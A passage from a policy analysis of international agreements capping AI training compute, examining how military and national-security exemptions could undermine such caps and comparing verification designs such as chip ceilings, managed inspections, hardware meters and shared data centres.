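A cap forbids any training run above a certain amount of computation, and an exemption can defeat it completely. As an illustration, suppose a state exempts a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. Each H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If 40% of that capacity goes into useful work, the cluster's speed is

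100,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4×10^19 FLOP a second.

It would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days and 5×10^26 in about 146.

Whether that breaks a cap depends on where negotiators set it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification, four of which include an outright cap. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. On the same assumptions, these are the times an exempt cluster would need:

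| Training compute (FLOP) | 100,000 exempt H100s | 10,000 exempt H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 293 days |
| 5×10^26 | 146 days | 4 years |
| 10^27 | 293 days | 8 years |

The stricter a cap on training compute is, the smaller an exemption needs to be to undermine it. An exemption for 10,000 chips would make a cap of 10^25 FLOP almost meaningless for the state that held it, but would hardly threaten a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

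Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that data centres account for enough of their chips' work that the remaining, unverified chip-hours would be too few for a violation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which about 8,000 chips could supply in a year. A state that exempted more chips than that could not use this method to show that it had stayed under a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

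A cluster of 100,000 H100s is small by commercial standards. Epoch AI's median estimates are that five leading developers each used the equivalent of 615,000 to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The exempt cluster would have about 6% of OpenAI's computing power and half a per cent of the world's. A government could therefore truthfully call its exemption a negligible share of the world's computing power and still have enough chips to break the cap in a month.

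The real times could be shorter, because newer chips are faster and an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second at 8-bit precision. But developing a model also takes research and experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI has estimated that they used most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. A military project that started from nothing might need many months of experiments before its 29-day run, but one that could copy a company's methods would need far fewer.

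The speed of such a run would also give other parties less time to respond. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a party give four months' notice before leaving a training cap. Finke chose that period partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data-centre facility so far took about four months, so members could still keep ahead of an outsider that had just started building. But an exempt cluster would already be built. If a government discovered a secret run and gave notice that day, its rival could finish four 10^26 runs before the notice expired.

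The wording of the exemption determines whether such a run would be illegal. If the exemption covers only inspection, the run violates the agreement, but outsiders are unlikely to detect it. If it also covers the cap, the run is lawful, and the agreement restricts only companies. This broader exemption could make matters worse, because a government that wanted a larger model would have a legal reason to move frontier development into the military.

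### Counting chips when one number is secret

Chip accounting can show whether a country has chips that nobody has declared. Every chip the country has made or bought must fall into one of four categories:

total stock = inspected + exempt + retired + unaccounted for

Suppose a country has acquired the equivalent of 5,000,000 H100s. Inspectors have counted 4,400,000, and disposal records show that it has retired 100,000. That leaves 500,000. If the exempt number is secret, all of these are possible:

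| Exempt | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0 |
| 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 400,000 |

The inspectors' figures are the same in every row, though the country is fully compliant in the first and has enough hidden chips in the last for four clusters the size of the one in the earlier illustration. Counting the other 4.5 million chips more carefully doesn't help inspectors tell these cases apart, because the equation still has two unknowns.

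Now suppose the country declares 480,000 exempt chips. The balance then shows 20,000 chips unaccounted for. The exemption no longer explains this gap, so other parties can demand an explanation. They can also see whether the number of exempt chips grows from year to year.

A dishonest government could declare 500,000 exempt chips, hide 100,000 of them elsewhere, and still make the balance close. Without some physical check on the exempt chips, the declared number is mainly useful as a definite claim that spies and whistleblowers could disprove. Even if the declaration is accurate, a closed balance shows only that no chips are missing, not how they are used. On the earlier assumptions, 480,000 exempt chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

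The total has to be accurate too, and outside estimates are not accurate enough. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, but about a million might stay unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't reveal its location, and Epoch AI had identified the data centres for only 15% of the total.

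Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists further gaps. Its figures for China leave out smuggled chips, and its world figures leave out unsold stock. It usually counts chips when the maker records the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on. In another analysis, Epoch AI assumed that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. An error of 2% in the total for the invented country with 5,000,000 chips would be as large as the 100,000-chip cluster.

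An agreement would therefore need the manufacturers' records. This is realistic because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to monitored sites. If they did, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Unless someone also records deliveries to exempt sites, an exemption removes that advantage, because inspectors would lose track of more new chips every year.

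The declaration would also have to give total computing power, not only the number of chips. Google's recent TPUv7 chip does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so 100,000 of them would count as 230,000 H100s.

Governments might accept this much disclosure. Baker and colleagues consider chip ownership less sensitive than chip use, since a list of data centres doesn't reveal a model or the methods behind it. They compare such a list to the base locations that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged. But a country hiding how few chips it had would still object.

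### Models, companies and buildings that cross the line

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count where a model goes after training. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, which anyone with access can copy exactly onto an ordinary storage device. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it. A state could use exempt chips to train a model above the cap and then give the weights to a company. Inspectors at the company's data centres would find no forbidden training, because it took place elsewhere.

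Verifiers might still find the model. One of Baker and colleagues' checks is whether a model in use came from the training its developer declared, so a powerful model with no training record would raise suspicion. The company could make detection harder by using the state's model to produce training data for a smaller model of its own, then declaring the smaller model.

Weights can also move from companies to the state. An army might license a commercial model that complied with every rule, then use exempt chips to remove its safeguards. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison limits post-training, the extra training that adapts a finished model, to 10^23 FLOP. The 100,000-chip cluster would exceed that limit in 42 minutes, and even 1,000 chips would exceed it in about three days. Even a small exemption would probably defeat such a rule. The state might also steal the model,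 which Trager and colleagues thought determined governments could do.

Recent contracts show how much the military and civilian AI sectors already overlap. In June and July 2025 the US Defense Department announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. All four companies also sell to the public, and they are among the five leading developers whose computing Epoch AI estimated. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have also partnered with AI companies, and they expect frontier models to become part of existing military tools as a result.

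The contracts are small next to the cost of frontier AI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so $200 million would cover about a day and a half of that spending. The military is buying access to models that companies train mainly for other customers, so an exemption for military use alone would leave the largest training runs open to inspection. If the exemption covered any work for a military customer, most of the leading American developers could claim it for their next training run.

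Buildings can change category as well. In October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to lease land for AI data centres at five of its bases. An exemption for military installations could cover a commercial data centre on such land, whereas an exemption based on purpose would not. A government could also lease a hall in an ordinary data centre to its army. If the number of exempt chips is public, moving 100,000 chips this way shows up as a sudden increase. If the number is secret, other parties see only 100,000 fewer chips to inspect, and the owner can say it has retired them.

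The new label would not have to last long, because a month would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run. The chips would not have to be in one place either. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, which is one reason they favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Twenty military sites of that size would have 100,000 chips in total, although each site might look too small to matter.

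### The case for starting with civilian AI

Trager and colleagues called the regulation of military AI urgent and wanted governments to pursue it alongside civilian rules. They argued that civilian rules should have priority because private firms led the field, such rules looked feasible, and arms control would be slow. Three years later, some of these reasons have held up better than others.

Private firms still lead. Trager and colleagues cited estimates that in 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI and American companies about $47 billion. By the end of 2025, five American technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These estimates rest largely on what companies and analysts disclose, so they are weak evidence against a secret state project. A military cluster of 100,000 chips could easily be among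 those whose owners Epoch AI cannot name.

A state-run frontier project is also a more serious prospect than it was in 2023. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI at or above human level. A year later Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to build scientific AI models using federal data, with private companies as partners. The mission is some way from a secret military laboratory, but Scher and Thiergart already design their verification methods for a future in which governments play a major part in AI development. A government in a hurry could also take control of a company that already had a million chips, instead of building its own project. A civilian-only agreement would allow this, and inspectors would then lose access to frontier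 development.

The claim that civilian rules are feasible has held up within countries but was too optimistic about agreements between them. The EU has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would settle the structure of the new international organisation within six months of a global summit. Britain hosted that summit in November 2023, but no body that certifies countries in this way has been created since. The import bans meant to enforce the standards would need American support, which looks doubtful while the President opposes "globalist regulation". Exempting the military removed one obstacle to an agreement, but others evidently remain.

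Arms control has been as slow as expected, and Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed to any inspection of military AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who want more work on military agreements, concede that arms control is not ready for frontier AI and that the technology may change before negotiators finish. This supports starting with civilian rules. But governments cannot safely wait for a state project to appear before starting military talks, because the talks could take years and the project's first large training run might take a month.

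Trager and colleagues also hoped that civilian rules would improve military AI, since armies depend on civilian technology and might come to expect the same reliability. The 2025 contracts support this, because a military that buys a commercial model gets whatever testing the developer has done. But a government may drop a supplier to avoid its restrictions. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. OpenAI then agreed to provide models for the Defense Department's classified networks. A safety standard that applied to every supplier would be harder to avoid by switching, but a government could still avoid it by training its own model.

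## Agreement designs that narrow or replace the exemption

The United States and China will probably keep some classified computing away from foreign inspectors, but negotiators can limit how much they withhold and what they may use it for. Designs range from the least intrusive, a declared number that requires no access to classified buildings, to the most intrusive, a shared data centre that would check the classified work itself. More intrusive designs provide more evidence about compliance but depend more on unfinished technology.

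### A ceiling on exempt chips

A state could exempt a fixed amount of computing power and declare that amount, as paragraph 14 requires for submarine fuel. Other governments would learn the total and whether it was growing, but not where the chips were or what they were used for.

The ceiling only helps if the exempt chips are too few to complete a forbidden training run in a useful time. On the earlier assumptions, an H100 does about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, or roughly 1.25×10^22 a year. Dividing a cap by that figure gives the number of chips that would need a full year to reach it:

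| Cap on a training run (FLOP) | Exempt H100s that reach it in one year |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 |
| 10^25 | 800 |
| 10^26 | 8,000 |
| 10^27 | 80,000 |

Depending on how strict it is, a cap on unmonitored chips would leave an army with anything from a few racks to a substantial cluster. The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and let anyone, whether an army or a university, keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitoring. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the training limit, even at 8-bit precision.

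A ceiling would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A ceiling of 8,000 chips would therefore have to fall to about 900 after two years and 300 after three to keep an exempt state equally far from the same capability. Few defence ministries would agree to such a cut every year.

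The chip balance can test whether the declared number is true only if other governments know the country's total stock. Some of the MIRI draft's rules for monitored clusters would help if negotiators also applied them to exempt chips. States would keep a register of serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so a government could not report 5,000 chips as scrap and install them elsewhere.

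None of this would reveal chips that never entered the register. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A state with a declared ceiling of 8,000 chips could plausibly hide several thousand more.

### Exempting uses but not large training runs

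An agreement could exempt an intelligence agency's use of AI but still cover every large training run, including the agency's own. Other governments would learn that a run was under way and roughly how big it was. The agency's queries, its intercepted data and any later adaptation of the model to secret tasks would stay hidden. This would suit the agency's government and the others fairly well, because much of what makes a state's model secret is added late in its development.

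Someone would still have to show that an exempt cluster was only running finished models and not training new ones. One way is to limit the speed of the connections between chips, which Scher and colleagues would allow inspectors to do. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that are training a model together have to exchange data much faster than chips that are only running one. An inspector could check the cabling in an agency's data centre without seeing what its computers were processing.

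Slow cables may not work for long, though. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about verification, including that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with very little loss of efficiency. Methods that work over long distances would probably also work over slow cables inside one building. The MIRI draft would restrict research into such methods, but a ban on research is even harder to verify than a ban on training.

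Declaration thresholds also miss small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the models' algorithmic innovations took fewer than eight H100s, or the equivalent, to develop. An exempt agency could therefore do a good deal of frontier research without starting a run large enough to declare.

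The distinction between using a model and building one may erode. The MIRI draft focuses on training partly because it was not clear that the models of August 2025 could do much to advance superintelligence through their own work. Scher now expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. An exemption for "use" would then cover a military cluster on which a finished model was designing its successor. The exemption still looks like the best available compromise for the next few years, but negotiators would be wise to give it an expiry date.

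### Keeping AI data centres off military bases

If a large AI cluster is inside an air base, inspectors cannot reach it without passing the aircraft. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, where possible, as a best practice for verification. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic arms, is a precedent. According to Scher and colleagues, it made monitoring easier by forbidding the two countries to keep intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites.

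Inspectors would see the AI building but nothing of the base. The rule would also prevent states from excusing an undeclared data centre as military, because any large cluster on a base would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Satellite imagery could help check compliance, since Scher and colleagues consider data centres with more than 100,000 H100s hard to hide. A rule against smaller clusters on bases would require on-site inspections.

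The rule protects only the secrecy of the site. An intelligence agency that moves its chips from a base to an industrial estate still has to hide its queries and intercepted data. Armed forces also have ordinary reasons to keep computers on bases, such as guards and closed networks, and a warship or command post needs some chips of its own. The rule would therefore have to allow small clusters, and the parties would still have to decide how small.

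Current practice is moving away from separating data centres from military bases. The US Air Force has offered companies land for data centres on five of its bases, and every lease makes separation more expensive later. Scher and colleagues don't ask for data centres to be separate from bases, and mention that some agreements might treat them as military facilities because of the danger they pose. That would improve their security but make foreign inspection harder to arrange.

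### Managed access to classified sites

Chemical-weapons inspectors let their host cover items unrelated to chemical weapons if the host addresses their suspicion in some other way. Inspectors at a classified data centre could similarly count the racks, compare serial numbers with the register, read the power meters and examine the cables while the operators kept screens and documents out of sight. The inspectors would learn the site's size and layout and something about its security, but would not see a model or any data.

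This would be enough to check a ceiling on chips or a limit on cable speed, but not what the chips had computed the month before, because that evidence is in the files the operators are entitled to hide.

The MIRI draft provides for fast inspections when cheating is suspected. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each party would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The inspections would be good at finding undeclared hardware, because a day is too short to move thousands of chips past a cordon. They would be poor at proving what the hardware had done, because the host would have time to stop a training run and wipe the records.

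The draft's voting rule weakens it further. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. This would in effect give a self-judging exemption to the two states most able to run a large secret project, though the text never mentions one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate version of the plan on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. This removes the veto but probably makes the plan much less appealing to the United States and China.

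An AI reviewer could handle the most revealing part of an inspection. Scher describes one that would read an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents but give human inspectors only the findings that concern compliance, such as the use of a forbidden training method. He has mainly AI companies in mind. Outsiders would need to know that the right review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewer. An intelligence agency would also worry that a program that had read all its code would be a very attractive target for foreign spies.

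### Hardware that confirms a rule without revealing the work

A device attached to an AI chip could in principle report whether any run had passed the limit on operations without disclosing the model, the data or the purpose of the work. Ansari describes a proposal called FlexHEG, in which a "guarantee processor" sits in a sealed enclosure with the chip and monitors every instruction and every transfer of data in or out. The processor could keep a running count of operations and detect when chips were working together, so that the same work was not counted twice.

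There are two other ways to build such a meter into a chip:

- Designers could scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which would use up an allowance of permitted computing and then stop the chip. Ansari puts the cost at less than 1% of an H100's area. No single failure would defeat the system, but each block would lie exposed on the chip.
- They could adapt the performance counters that H100s already contain. This is the cheapest option and the weakest against a hostile owner, since engineers designed those counters for debugging and the chip's own software can reach them.

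Rival armies would also have to trust whoever made the chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, so the Chinese military would have good reason to distrust a built-in meter. Baker and colleagues therefore consider devices outside the chip, which both governments could examine before installation. A network tap would intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the work the operator had declared. Simple sensors could measure power use. Operators could add some versions of these devices to chips they already own.

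A meter that can only report is much more likely to be acceptable at military sites than one that can also switch chips off, because no military would want to depend on chips that a foreign government had any part in disabling. The MIRI draft includes remote deactivation among its possible methods, so that the Executive Council could disable chips whose compliance nobody could verify. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification device that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use.

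Ansari argues that the realistic standard for chip meters is tamper-evidence, the standard the IAEA works to, under which a state might break into a meter but could not hide that it had done so. Someone has to inspect the seals to detect tampering, so even with good meters, a classified site would still need occasional managed access. A visitor checking seals, however, needs to see much less than one trying to find out what the chips are doing.

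### A data centre that both sides have checked

Harack and colleagues combine these ideas in the most ambitious scheme. Because they assume that treaties may have to govern even secret military and intelligence work in detail, any method they propose has to be compatible with secrecy. They rate what governments could verify now and what they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Rules on | If implemented today | After five years of serious effort |
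|---|---|---|
| Computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These ratings are the judgement of a large group of specialists and do not come from trials. Weapons rate poorly because they move, so equipment installed in a data centre cannot reach them, and because armies closely guard how the weapons work. A "yes" for data centres means only that the method should work; a government might still not agree to it.

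The scheme has two parts. Data centres would install narrow-purpose verification hardware, and governments would set up a mutually verified data centre, one whose machines and software each side had examined for itself. The shared centre could run calculations on secret material without showing the material to anyone. Baker and colleagues describe checks that would suit such a centre, and with them an inspection of a military training run might go like this:

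1. The army declares the work its chips have done. Devices at its data centre have meanwhile recorded traces of that work, such as network traffic and power use.
2. The shared centre receives the declared code and data in protected form and repeats part of the work.
3. The centre compares its results with the army's. If they match, the declaration is probably accurate.
4. It compares the computing that the declared work should have needed with the total that the sensors recorded. A large difference would suggest an undeclared run.
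5. It tells the other governments whether the army passed, and keeps the code, the data and the model to itself.

The army's secrets are safe only as long as the shared centre is secure. A hidden flaw in its chips could expose the classified models of every country that used it, so spies would have reason to put enormous effort into compromising it. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design and how to recognise code and data specially prepared to fool a check that repeats only part of the work. Harack and colleagues consider putting the centre on neutral ground, which would keep it out of either rival's hands but would mean that both had to worry about a third government.

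An intelligence agency would be very unlikely to send intercepted messages to a building that Chinese or American engineers had inspected, even if cryptographers promised that the messages would stay secret. It might send the record of a large general training run, because most of the data in such a run is not secret. The shared centre therefore seems most useful in combination with an exemption for uses. The centre would check the large runs, and the agencies would not have to send it their daily work.

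### Covering every data centre or only the military's

The MIRI draft contains no military exemption, but Article VII allows verification methods to vary with how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. More sensitive sites "might have more technical/automated verification methods" and give foreign inspectors less physical access. According to the commentary, armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but somebody must still verify that their data centres are not being used for dangerous AI work. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance about a site, its AI hardware must be switched off, and inspectors must confirm that it stays off.

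The concession covers only chip monitoring, and Article IV, on training, makes no similar allowance. Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit the training code and give the agreement's technical staff supervised access to the data, some of which may be classified, according to the commentary. American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing, at the site. A US Army model of 10^23 FLOP, tiny by current standards, would therefore need a Chinese inspector's written approval. The technical body may authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities" that its head considers safe, but the list does not mention military work.

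The draft also does little to protect secrets once inspectors have them. Its technical body must pass everything it receives, including monitoring data and inspection results, unfiltered to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues included this because they expect both governments to insist on reaching their own conclusions. But it shares far more than a device that reports only "yes" or "no" would, and it gives each side's armed forces a strong reason to disclose as little as possible. In the version from If Anyone Builds It, the international agency keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. That would protect secrets better, provided the two rivals trusted the agency.

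Fujimoto and Benz propose almost the opposite, which is to monitor computing for military AI and leave the rest of the economy alone. They argue that controls on general-purpose AI are contentious because they may concentrate power and harm innovation, privacy and competitiveness. A regime for military systems would avoid most of these problems. Participating countries would build tamper-resistant equipment to track how much computing their armed forces use for AI development, and would agree on which models, code, data and logs inspectors could see.

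The proposal rests on the hypothesis that the amount of computing predicts danger better for military AI than for AI in general. Fujimoto and Benz propose testing it by studying how computing affects the abilities of autonomous weapons and of systems for tactical and strategic planning. The hypothesis may not hold, because a drone can recognise a target with a small model that needs little computing to train, and the harm it does depends heavily on its weapon and its orders.

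Their boundary has the same weakness as a military exemption, but in reverse. They count a system as military if armed forces develop, operate or merely use it. The US Defense Department buys frontier models from companies, which do nearly all the training. If monitors followed those models back to the companies, they would be regulating commercial AI after all. If they checked only the defence ministry, they would miss most of the computing, and an army could escape the regime by buying more of its models from companies.

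Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI with biological weapons, where decades of talks have produced no formal verification system because so many governments and companies do the research, the skills have spread around the world and most of the technology is dual-use. They expect military AI to be harder still, and write that greater openness about it currently looks like an insurmountable hurdle. Under their proposal, the most secretive users of AI would have to open up first while everyone else remained unmonitored. The proposal could still help with an agreement confined to autonomous weapons, if the hypothesis holds. For a cap on frontier training, the MIRI draft covers the right data centres, but neither army is likely to accept its terms.

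### When better monitoring leads to less access

Daley, whose account of the 1963 test-ban talks appeared earlier, raises an objection that applies to every design that relies on monitoring. Suppose China installs better sensors at American data centres to make cheating harder. The sensors also reveal more about matters unrelated to the agreement, so the United States restricts access. China now sees less and trusts less, so it demands more, and the United States makes the same demands in return. Better monitoring can therefore leave both sides with less information than before. A national-security exemption is the most complete restriction of this kind, and a government might well ask for one partway through an agreement that began without it.

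His remedy is a channel that carries only the compliance result and that the inspected state can check. A device that outputs "yes" or "no" once a week reveals at most 52 bits a year, while a power meter that takes a reading every second produces more than 31 million readings a year.

Even if such a channel held up against a hostile government, which Daley admits is conjecture, a reported violation would be hard to prove. The accused government would say that the device was faulty, and the accuser would have no evidence except the device's "no". Settling the dispute would take logs, code or a visit, which the device was meant to make unnecessary. An agreement that used such devices would need rules, settled in advance, for what a state must open after a bad result, and managed access would be the natural model for them.

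Daley's objection applies less to designs that measure less. A declared ceiling gives rivals almost nothing to analyse, while continuous monitoring of chips gives them a great deal. This is a reason to process the chip readings inside the sealed device instead of sending them abroad.

### Which parts exist

Most of the simple components exist, and most of the ones that would protect military secrets do not. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones treaties need most are also the least mature. The following table combines his ratings with the lists of Baker and colleagues, from July 2025, and the precedents that Scher and colleagues collected:

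| Component | State of development |
|---|---|
| Cameras, seals and inspectors | In use: the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites |
| Whistleblower programmes | In use in other fields, and quick to set up |
| Cloud billing records and power meters | In use, but power readings alone cannot identify AI training |
| Software that recognises AI training | Works when operators cooperate; untested against deliberate disguise |
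| Security features and counters in AI chips | In chips already, but not secure enough to rely on against a hostile state |
| Network taps and sensors for treaty checks | Need design work, unless existing products turn out to be suitable |
| Tamper-proof meters in or beside the chip | Proposed; no working prototype |
| Shared data centre for confidential checks | Proposed; still to be built |

The recognition software is the closest to a prototype. A laboratory may have built one of the missing items since these surveys, but a prototype would still be far from equipment that two rival armies trusted.

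Estimates of the remaining time range from three to eight years. Ansari cites an estimate for on-chip meters of five and a half to eight years, including the time for new chips to spread. Scher and colleagues draw on the same underlying study but use its figures for security against capable states, which are two to five years of development. They hope that engineers could then fit the devices to existing chips in one or two years, provided that somebody was already tracking those chips, for a total of three to seven years. Harack and colleagues estimate five years, but they assume a serious effort and count from when governments begin to pay for it.

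An agreement signed before then could use only the measures in the top half of the table. It could include a declared ceiling, a ban on large clusters at military bases, and visits to count chips and check cables. It could also protect people who report a secret project. Scher and colleagues would offer these people asylum, because they doubt that foreign intelligence services can reliably see what happens inside military facilities. Scher also suggests rewarding them, as an American financial regulator has done, paying informants more than $2 billion since 2010. How well this works would depend on how many people knew about the project and how loyal they were, so a small team inside an intelligence agency would be the hardest case.
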